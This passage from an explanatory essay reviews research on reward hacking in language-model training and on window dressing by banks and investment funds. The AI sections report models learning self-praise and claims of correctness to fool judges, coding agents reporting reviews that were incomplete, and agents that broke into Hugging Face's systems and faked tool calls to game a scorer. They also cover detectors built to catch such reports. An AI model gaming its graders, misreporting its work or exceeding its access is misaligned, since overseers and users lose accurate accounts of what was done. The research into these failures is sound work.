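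The rewarded feature was a particular set of words, a fixed three-part format, a polite or well-wishing tone, or self-praise. Wang and colleagues tested each feature on two tasks, following detailed instructions from the VerInstruct dataset and answering health questions from HealthBench. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, in each of the eight resulting settings. The training algorithm generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

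In six of the eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature, and the training score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were the polite tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to learn that they raised the training score.

Rewarding self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model with lower scores than it had before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. The model often put the self-praise in a postscript saying that the answer had done what the user needed.

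A researcher who looked only at Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, could have missed the problem. The model trained with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the training exploited.

### Why the model found some features sooner

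To compare when gaming began across runs, Wang and colleagues measured the average bonus over all answers and the percentage of top-scoring answers that contained the feature at each training step. With a bonus of 0.5, an average of 0.10 means that one answer in five received it. They smoothed both measures over five steps and defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which both passed a threshold. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the onset that came up most often.

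They then looked at whether the feature already went together with good answers early in training, before any gaming had begun. They measured this with an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\text{odds of the feature in successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers}} .$$

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers. Self-praise had a ratio of about a half, so it was more common in bad answers.

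| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features with low ratios generally took longer to emerge. Wang and colleagues explain that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces the feature along with the answers, so the model produces it more often and has more chances to collect the bonus. When a feature usually accompanies bad answers, the clean score discourages it. The self-praise runs ended worst, but a developer who checked them at step 400 would have found little wrong.

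The relationship is less reliable than Wang and colleagues claim. They repeated two of the settings, the fixed format on VerInstruct and the particular words on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. In both repeats, the format had the higher odds ratio but a much later onset, at step 316 against 133 for the words with the smaller bonus, and step 262 against 70 with the larger one. The format may have been harder to learn. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66 per cent of attempts and each of the others in at least 95 per cent.

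Agents started gaming the evaluator earlier when the bonus was larger, as one would expect if they respond to the evaluator's weights. But the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the format spread after that. The share of answers using the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the bonus.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Developers outside the laboratory have no separate clean score to watch. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent as a detector that reads only what a developer would normally have: the questions, rubrics, answers and training scores at each step. It compares early answers with late ones to look for a feature that has become more common, measures how often that feature occurs, and then searches more closely around the step where the rise seems to begin.

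On the six runs with gaming, the best version of the detector missed the onset by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, missed it by an average of 46 steps when running on a Claude Opus model. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm on any of the three health runs. This is understandable, since a single answer that ends by inviting further questions looks normal, and only someone who compares answers from different stages of training would see the change. The test included no runs without gaming, so it didn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

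### Judges with biases of their own

Models also learn to exploit judges' biases that researchers didn't deliberately introduce. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a verbal equivalent in *OPD Before RL*, which compares two ways to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model imitates complete answers written by a larger teacher model that has seen the rubric. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the small model writes its own answers, and the teacher gives the probability of each possible next word at every point. After either preparation, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train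 the small model on science questions, with another language model, Qwen3-32B, judging its answers.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers contained phrases claiming that the answer was correct or met the rubric, compared with 1.7 per cent of the distilled model's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade these answers, telling it to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The fine-tuned model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

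One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned model's answer stated that it presented the required formulas, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to the distilled model, which wrote out actual formulas.

Such errors can also remove the incentive to improve. The training algorithm learns from differences in score between eight answers to the same question. By step 600, all eight of the fine-tuned model's answers received full marks on 41.2 per cent of the questions, so on those questions the rubric score no longer gave a real answer any advantage over an empty claim.

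The judge regraded only answers with suspicious phrases, so at most 1.7 per cent of the distilled model's answers could lose marks. The small drop in its score on regrading, from 0.894 to 0.889, is therefore weaker evidence of its honesty than it seems. Separate tests, in which GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under strict instructions, give a fairer comparison. The distilled models still scored higher on the science questions, but by much less: 0.735 against 0.682 for the smaller of two models and 0.829 against 0.815 for the larger.

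In a further run, the researchers asked the teacher simply to write complete example answers, whereas they had originally told it to maximise its rubric score. The fine-tuned model learned a different shortcut, which was to write outlines of what an answer should contain, such as an explanation and a numerical example, without supplying them. One outline about computer storage received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6 per cent of the answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

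### Checking the judge against a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's ordinary mistakes affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but did not influence the training.

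Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it did not rise, staying between 15 and 28 per cent. Since one dissenting panel member was enough to exclude a case, the real share of undeserved credit may have been higher.

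The judge made ordinary mistakes. It gave full credit for half of a two-part criterion, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training or between the two judges. The model could get more out of the mistakes the judge already made, so it didn't need to find new ways to fool the judge.

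A judge that applies the rubric correctly solves only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

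Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the contents of the rubrics caused the decline. About 90 per cent of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 per cent were for being correct or leaving something out. This resembles salience weighting, because a judge easily notices a fact on the checklist, while an error that no criterion mentions may not lower the score. They didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance was the cause.

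The paper also proposes a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. The method is to show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and then measure how much less probable the model makes that answer when it can't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the judge's scores kept rising.

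### Reports of reviews that never happened

These experiments used small models and single answers. The largest commercial models do long tasks with tools. Outsiders can't see how developers trained these models, but they can compare what an agent reports with what it did.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called OverclaimBench, in which an agent is told to review a collection of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the model's context window, the tools work, and nothing in the instructions encourages cheating. The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 1,140 runs.

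The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent ended with a misleading report: the agent claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent and didn't mention the gap in 27.5 per cent. The rate of misleading reports after incomplete reviews ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had designed the files to make thorough review demanding, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

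Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, which allowed them to see what a user would lose by trusting the report.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

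Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. Although these honest agents didn't review better, users could tell from their reports that somebody still needed to look at the rest.

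In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, which are copies of the agent that each take part of the job. Delegation increased the number of complete reviews, but when a review with delegation was incomplete, the report was still misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

### Reports from real programming work

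Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult, but agents also misreport in everyday use. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real conversations with coding agents. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 per cent of the reports, and most of those contained two or more.

To learn what such claims look like, they examined 339 others that the agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to an online repository and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the requested change never reached the right one. In another, the agent reported that the live service was running its fix and was healthy. The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version.

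Both agents had done real work, and the successful checks made their reports more convincing. An evaluator who looked for passing tests at the end of either run would have found them. Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. These averages cover only false claims that users noticed, so they don't include the effects of mistakes that nobody caught.

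Yang and colleagues used the patterns in these cases to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the preceding work, and checks each claim that the record could confirm or contradict. In a test on 2,356 claims, it found 87 per cent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the record and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

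The judges in Advani's study did far worse, and confident closing messages often misled them. But those judges were older models, and they had to decide whether an entire run had succeeded, which is harder than comparing one statement at a time with the record, as FaithDetector does. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though the installer normally creates it. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

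### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead by omission when the work has gone well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote questions about agents' work on 37 programming tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A language model answered 52.0 per cent correctly from the agents' reports alone and 92.7 per cent from the full record. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap at the end was still 35 percentage points.

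In one task, an agent found that its change could cause a server error for some users after they changed their password. It never explained this condition in its reports. A supervisor who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

A report is much shorter than the record, so it has to omit something. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same length, the share of correct answers rose by only about eight percentage points. Much of the information may therefore be missing because the reports are short, rather than because the agents were trying to look good. Length limits don't explain the false claims in OverclaimBench, because an agent can admit in one sentence that it hasn't read some files.

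### Evidence of effort shifting

Most of this evidence concerns misreporting. To detect effort shifting, researchers have to examine the work that nobody scored.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing so. It asks coding agents to build a new agent from a written description, such as one that translates scientific documents. The coding agent can repeatedly test its work on two example cases and see the scores. The finished product is then tested on six hidden cases, which also cover requirements that the examples leave out. Products with a final score of at least 90 on the examples averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases.

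Agents that put their effort where they can see a score would produce this pattern, but so could agents that tried to meet every requirement and failed at the harder ones, and the hidden cases were harder by design. Extra example cases and an explicit instruction to test the product changed the scores, but the hidden results stayed low. To establish that the agents shifted their effort, researchers would have to show that they could have met the neglected requirements if those had counted towards the visible score.

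### Error, imitation or reward

An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened may have lost track of what it did, since long tasks produce long records. A main agent may also repeat a subagent's false claim without checking it. None of these studies measured how often agents understate their work, so we can't tell whether the mistakes mostly favour the agent, as we would expect if agents were gaming their evaluators.

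But confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues put their questions directly to the agents that had done the work, they answered 93.6 per cent correctly, so the information was usually available to them. Ryan Greenblatt similarly reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 would often skip part of a large task and say it had finished, but would immediately admit the omission when asked whether it had followed the full instructions. The question itself may have prompted the model to check, so neither observation shows what the model was representing when it wrote the report.

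Greenblatt reports that models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where a visible failure was most likely, and to list everything else they had done. They could also persuade AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete, sometimes even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Greenblatt calls this general tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and expects that its main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. This is one researcher's account of unusually difficult and autonomous work, mostly with two models since replaced by newer ones. It is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't establish the cause.

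Imitation is another possible source of self-praise. The teacher in *OPD Before RL* was instructed to maximise its rubric score, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its example answers included praise for themselves. A model that copied these answers would already praise itself when reinforcement learning began. The distilled model rarely did so, although the same judge would have given it undeserved marks for it. Having a judge that rewarded self-praise was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour within 600 steps.

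Imitation and reward can work together, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and imitation helps determine which behaviour the model produces. This would explain why Qwen3-4B never learned to collect the bonus for a polite tone on VerInstruct, where polite phrases were rare.

The best evidence that reward can cause the behaviour comes from CHERRL, because the researchers trained the same model on the same tasks with and without the bonus. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. This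 shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants, but not how much of the overclaiming in finished products comes from this.

When o3 misdescribed what it had done, OpenAI blamed its graders for giving credit to attempts that looked successful, according to Smyth and colleagues. The company responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with possible but tedious ones, or other parts of the models' training may have outweighed it.

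Smyth and colleagues point out that overclaiming could arise even if the grader never made a mistake. Suppose the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Finishing the job and saying it was finished would then always earn the same reward, so training couldn't teach the model which of them mattered. The difference would appear only later, on a task where the work is laborious but claiming to have finished is still easy.

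The explanations call for different remedies. Developers need to give the grader better evidence if it can't tell claims from work, and to use harder tasks if the training tasks never separated the two. Showing the grader the full record would help in the first case, but agents may then try to game the record as well. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident where agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

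### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on long tasks while varying only how much weight the evaluator gives to the final or best step. Such an experiment would directly test whether overweighting salient or final moments causes agents to shift their effort or misreport. Researchers could train several copies of one model on the same tasks, with a grader that scores every step. For one copy, every step would count in proportion to its value. For the others, the last or best step would count for more. After training, a separate grader would measure the quality of each step.

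If the model of effort in the previous section is right, the heavily weighted steps should improve and the rest should get worse. The damage should be greatest when extra effort brings moderately diminishing returns. Researchers could also test whether agents misreport only after they run out of easy ways to improve the last step, as the model predicts.

Self-praise in CHERRL is a related case, but the model gave single answers instead of working through many steps. It often put the praise at the end, though it received the bonus wherever the praise appeared. The praise added nothing to the value of the answer. The experiment therefore tested whether a model learns to misreport when rewarded for it, not whether it would move real work from the middle of a task to the end.

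The simulated evaluator in B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, compares short clips from different points in a run and gives more weight to the later steps of each clip. The end of a clip is usually not the end of the task, so an agent trained on these comparisons can't raise its score by saving its effort for the end of the task.

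## Window dressing by banks and investment funds

Banking regulators have unintentionally come close to running the missing experiment on end weighting, with banks instead of AI agents. In 2016 they began phasing in extra requirements for the world's most important banks, based on a score that depends mostly on a single day's balance sheet. Some banks had a much stronger reason than others to look small on that day, so researchers could compare how the two groups behaved before and after the rule took effect.

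### How one day's balance sheet sets a capital requirement

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed. The bank's capital, roughly its shareholders' own money, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of banking regulators, decided that a bank should hold more capital if its failure could damage the global financial system. Regulators call such a bank a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB.

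The Committee gives each large bank a yearly score based on its share of several kinds of business, including lending to other financial firms, cross-border business and derivatives. If $x_k$ is the bank's amount of business $k$, $X_k$ is the total for the largest banks and $a_k$ is the weight of that business, then

$$\text{score}=10{,}000\sum_k a_k\,\frac{x_k}{X_k}.$$

A bank with an average share of 1 per cent would therefore score 100 points. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises to 1.5 per cent at 230 points and keeps rising in steps. As Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) point out in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, moving from 229 points to 230 raises the capital a bank must hold by half a per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

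Some parts of the score, such as the value of payments a bank handles, cover the whole year. But Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, calculate that nearly 87 per cent of the weight falls on figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. If every day counted equally, the last day would get about 0.3 per cent. The scoring rule itself therefore overweights the final day, and every bank knows the date in advance.

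### Before and after the reporting date

Suppose a bank has €1,000 billion of assets, or €400 billion after risk weighting, and a score of 140. In late December it lets €100 billion of short-term loans to other financial firms expire and uses the money to repay €100 billion of its own short-term borrowing.

| € billion | Early December | 31 December | Mid-January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and companies | 600 | 600 | 600 |
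| Short-term loans to financial firms | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| Securities and cash | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| **Total assets** | **1,000** | **900** | **1,000** |
| Customers' deposits | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Short-term borrowing from financial firms | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Bonds issued | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Capital | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Score (points)** | **140** | **121** | **140** |

Total size has a weight of 20 per cent in the score, while lending to financial firms and borrowing from them have weights of 6.67 per cent each. If the largest banks together have €80,000 billion of assets and €8,000 billion each of such lending and borrowing, the score falls by

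$$10{,}000\left(0.2\times\frac{100}{80{,}000}+2\times 0.0667\times\frac{100}{8{,}000}\right)\approx 19 .$$

The bank drops below 130 points and avoids a surcharge of about €4 billion. Its ratio of capital to total assets, a simplified version of regulators' leverage ratio, also rises from 5 to 5.6 per cent. A bank that started at 200 points could make the same trades without reducing its surcharge.

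A real bank has to plan ahead. It can estimate its score from last year's result and its growth since then, but it can't be certain, because the score also depends on what other banks do. Naylor and colleagues observe that banks making large cuts seem to aim comfortably below the threshold.

Short-term business is the easiest to cut. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank borrows cash by selling a security and promising to buy it back at a set price, often within days. The security stays on the bank's balance sheet and the cash is added, so every repo still open on the reporting date makes the bank look larger.

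Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, used daily records to reconstruct when banks cut their repos. Banks began to cut two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before it, and overnight repos only in the last two days. In each case, the cuts began when a new contract would still have been running on the reporting date.

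After the date passes, the bank can borrow and lend as before. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, publishes the list of G-SIBs the following November. By then, the bank in the example has been back at its normal size for ten months.

### Separating window dressing from a seasonal lull

Banks' business may fall on 31 December for reasons other than avoiding the surcharge. Their customers may want to hold cash or trade less over the holidays, and several taxes, levies and other regulations use the same date. Garcia and colleagues cite Kotomin and Winters, who argued that banks' balance sheets shrink at the end of a quarter because customers change their behaviour, not because banks decide to look smaller.

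Naylor and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing banks with different amounts to gain, using confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. Fifteen of these banks usually scored no more than 40 points below a threshold, where a modest cut could save them from a higher surcharge. The other 55 were usually above a threshold or further away. A seasonal lull should affect both groups, and there is no reason for it to start affecting the first group more in 2016.

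The researchers looked at derivatives that banks trade directly with one another or with customers. They measured these by notional amount, the sum used to calculate the payments. If two banks agree to swap interest payments on €100 million, the notional amount is €100 million, even though they never exchange that sum. Notional amounts can therefore be very large, and they totalled about €632 trillion worldwide in 2022.

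Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5 per cent at the end of the year. The reduction then changed little among the 55 banks, but grew to more than 20 per cent in 2019 among the 15 banks near a threshold. After adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rule increased the year-end reduction at these 15 banks by 8 percentage points. They put the total effect at about €30 trillion, or roughly half of the year-end fall.

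The euro figure may be too high. The paper gives the following formula for window dressing, where $Q_3$, $Q_4$ and $Q_1$ are a bank's derivatives at the end of September, December and the following March:

$$W=\frac{(Q_3-Q_4)+(Q_1-Q_4)}{\tfrac12\,(Q_3+Q_1)} .$$

If a bank's derivatives are 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March, they have dipped by 10 per cent, but the formula gives 20 per cent because it counts the fall and the recovery separately. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the effect was about €14 trillion. Their alternative measures that count the dip once give 6 to 8 percentage points, or €21 trillion to €28 trillion. All of these figures are large, and the estimate that the rule explains half of the year-end fall doesn't depend on the double counting.

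The result is more sensitive to how the researchers define "near a threshold". It held for three of their five definitions but was not statistically significant for the two that included banks up to 15 or 25 points above a threshold. This is somewhat expected, because banks just above a threshold made smaller cuts. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expected supervisors to use their discretion to move them back up. However, the researchers chose their main definition after looking at a graph of the same data, which makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

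The difference between the groups was also not statistically significant in 2020 or 2021. One likely reason is that the first group contained the same 15 banks throughout, although banks' scores changed. By 2021 only seven banks in the whole sample were just below a threshold, compared with 16 in 2017. The estimated effect was larger for repos than for derivatives but only marginally significant, and quarterly data are poorly suited to studying contracts that can last only one night.

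Despite these weaknesses, the pattern is hard to explain as a seasonal lull, because the year-end reduction was largest among banks that were able to cut back and had a reason to. Since 2016, the reduction averaged 9 per cent across all the banks and 14 per cent among those with large trading businesses. It reached 22 per cent among the ten trading banks that were typically just below a threshold and did not face a higher national surcharge that would make the global one irrelevant.

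### How many banks avoided a higher requirement

Garcia and colleagues asked whether the cuts were large enough to change the surcharges. They used quarterly data from 166 banks in the European Union between 2014 and 2020 to estimate the banks' scores on other dates. Thirteen banks would have faced a higher requirement at least once if regulators had used figures from an adjacent quarter. Three would have joined the list of G-SIBs, and ten would have moved to a higher surcharge. Together, the 13 banks saved an estimated €31 billion of capital a year.

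Six of the banks fell below a threshold at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and were above it again by March. A steadily shrinking bank would not have recovered each time, so this repeated fall and recovery is better evidence of window dressing than a low December figure alone.

The estimate depends on what banks outside the European Union were doing, because the score measures a bank's share of the worldwide total. Garcia and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the worldwide totals fell by 15 per cent in the last quarter, and 11 of the 13 banks still avoided a higher requirement. But their main comparison used estimated scores for September and March and official scores for December. When they estimated all three the same way, the number of banks fell from 13 to nine, or to five in the extreme case. Several banks seem to have avoided a higher requirement, but 13 is nearer the top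 of the plausible range.

Other studies found the same pattern in different data:

| Study | Banks | Year-end result |
|---|---|---|
| Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* | 97 in the euro area | G-SIBs' scores fell by 11.6 points more than those of banks that didn't have to report a score |
| Garcia and colleagues | 166 in the European Union | G-SIBs' scores fell by 12 points more than those of other reporting banks |
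| Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* | Large international banks | G-SIBs cut their exposures about twice as much as other banks |

In a study published by the German central bank, Pliszka and Schlam followed the banks for eight years. The G-SIBs also increased their exposures about twice as strongly as other banks early in the new year. The pattern was clearest among G-SIBs that were close to a threshold or already had a high surcharge. Behn and colleagues likewise found that cuts were larger near thresholds and that banks with a lot of repo business reduced their scores by about 7 points more than others.

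G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways, so a larger year-end reduction doesn't by itself show that the surcharge caused it. Comparisons near the thresholds are more persuasive. The rule may also have achieved part of its purpose. Behn and colleagues found that G-SIBs' scores dipped each December but also fell over the long run, and they interpret the long-run decline as the response regulators intended.

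### Daily evidence from the repo market

Bassi and colleagues had daily records of individual repos by 36 large euro-area banks from September 2016 to June 2021, which let them look more closely at banks' decisions. The repo volume on the banks' balance sheets fell by about 12.5 per cent, or €66 billion, before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 per cent, or €132 billion, before the end of a year.

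Repo rates fell, which suggests that banks no longer wanted the cash. If the firms that lend to banks had withdrawn from the market, banks would have had to pay more to borrow. The timing also points to the banks, because the cuts began on a different day for each length of contract, and a general loss of interest in trading would not be staggered in this way.

At every quarter-end, banks had to report their leverage ratio, which improves when total assets shrink. Only the year-end figures also affected their G-SIB score. Banks with low leverage ratios cut their repos more at both quarter-ends and year-ends, and G-SIBs made especially large cuts at year-end. The researchers found no such difference between banks with high and low risk-weighted capital ratios, which cutting repos does little to improve.

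Naylor and colleagues describe a further test from the same research. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that would appear on their balance sheets but kept up those that would not. G-SIBs further from a threshold cut neither. The comparison is close to ideal, but it involved only six banks, three in each group.

### What window dressing costs

Window dressing can leave a bank with too little capital for the risk it poses during the rest of the year. It can also shift the burden onto banks that don't do it, because the score measures each bank's share of the total, and that share grows when competitors shrink. If all the others cut their year-end business by a tenth, a bank with a score of 125 could rise above 135 and become a G-SIB. Banks can't easily suspend ordinary lending to households for two weeks, so the system favours banks that trade heavily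 in financial markets over banks that mainly serve the public.

The cuts also disrupt markets. A pension fund or company that wants to lend cash safely over the new year finds fewer banks willing to take it and earns less interest. Naylor and colleagues cite research by Munyan, who found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from the US repo market at quarter-ends, which affected bond markets and money market funds. A financial shock on such a date could do more damage than usual. However, predictable disruption is easier to prepare for, and these studies estimate the fall in activity much better than the harm it causes.

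When the Basel Committee proposed to change the rule in 2024, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three associations that represent banks and other financial firms, replied that the proposal didn't rest on robust evidence of window dressing. This is a reasonable criticism of studies that show only a fall at year-end, but it is less convincing against the comparisons near thresholds. The associations also had an interest in opposing the change, because their members would have to pay to report more data.

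The Committee went ahead with the changes, and the Bank for International Settlements announced the final version in October 2026 in *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). Researchers had recommended using averages over the year instead of a single day's figures.

### Funds that tidy their portfolios

Investment funds also report on known dates, but their managers want to look skilful rather than small. Suppose a fund has $100 million in a stock that falls by 20 per cent during a quarter. On the last day, the manager sells it and puts the remaining $80 million into a stock that has already risen by 30 per cent. Anyone who sees the second stock in the fund's published holdings and assumes the fund owned it all quarter would expect a gain of 30 per cent, although the fund lost 20 per cent.

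*Window Dressing by Pension Fund Managers* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studied 769 American pension funds and found that managers sold poorly performing stocks more heavily in the fourth quarter, when the organisations that employed them examined the portfolios most closely. Many investors sell losing stocks in December to reduce their tax bills, but pension funds have little reason to do so because their gains are generally exempt from tax. The evidence was indirect, because quarterly holdings don't show which day a manager made a trade or why.

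Musto's *Investment Decisions Depend on Portfolio Disclosures* (1999) used more frequent data on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt. It reported that funds that could hold either government or private debt held more government debt around disclosure dates than at other times. This supports the general idea that managers change their holdings to look better before disclosing them to investors, though these managers were trying to look safe rather than claim credit for successful stocks.

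Investors can see a fund's poor return as well as its impressive holdings, so it isn't obvious why window dressing would attract them. In *Window Dressing in Mutual Funds*, Agarwal, Gay and Ling (2014) proposed that it could work because of a reporting delay. American funds could publish their holdings up to 60 days after the end of the quarter. If a fund performed well during the delay, investors might believe that the manager had changed course and chosen good stocks, but if it performed badly, the mismatch between its holdings and its return would look suspicious.

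They measured the mismatch by subtracting the fund's actual return over the quarter from the return its published holdings would have earned. In the example above, this is 50 percentage points. Funds with signs of window dressing attracted more money than other funds when they did well during the delay, and less when they did badly. Window dressing therefore seems to have misled some investors, but others penalised the funds. The managers of these funds tended to have poor past results and high trading costs, and the funds went on to perform worse.

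### Raising prices in the last minutes of a quarter

A manager can also improve a fund's reported return without changing which stocks it owns. Suppose a fund owns a million shares of a small company, priced at $10 each. Just before the market closes on the last day of the quarter, the manager buys another 20,000 shares, which pushes the price to $10.10. The original million shares are now worth $100,000 more on paper. If the price returns to $10 the next morning, the fund loses at most $2,000 on the shares it bought.

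Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) found evidence of such trades in *Leaning for the Tape*. Prices and trading surged in the last minutes of the quarter, most strongly in stocks held by the funds with the most to gain from a better return. They estimated that the trades inflated the prices of funds' portfolios by about 0.5 per cent a year for funds that owned large companies and well over 2 per cent for funds that owned small ones, whose share prices are easier to move. The gain is temporary because prices fall at the start of the next quarter. Investors who buy into the fund at the inflated price pay too much, whether or not the higher return influenced their decision.

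Later research found a similar pattern among hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions. *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2013) found that the 25 per cent of stocks in which hedge funds had the largest holdings rose by an abnormal 0.30 per cent on the last day of the quarter and fell back by 0.25 per cent the next day. Much of the rise came in the last minutes of trading. But among American mutual funds, the practice declined after 2001 as regulators paid more attention to it, according to *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping among U.S. Mutual Funds* (Duong and Meschke, 2020). The behaviour seems to depend on how likely managers are to get caught as well as on what they can gain.

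### Which cases are misreporting?

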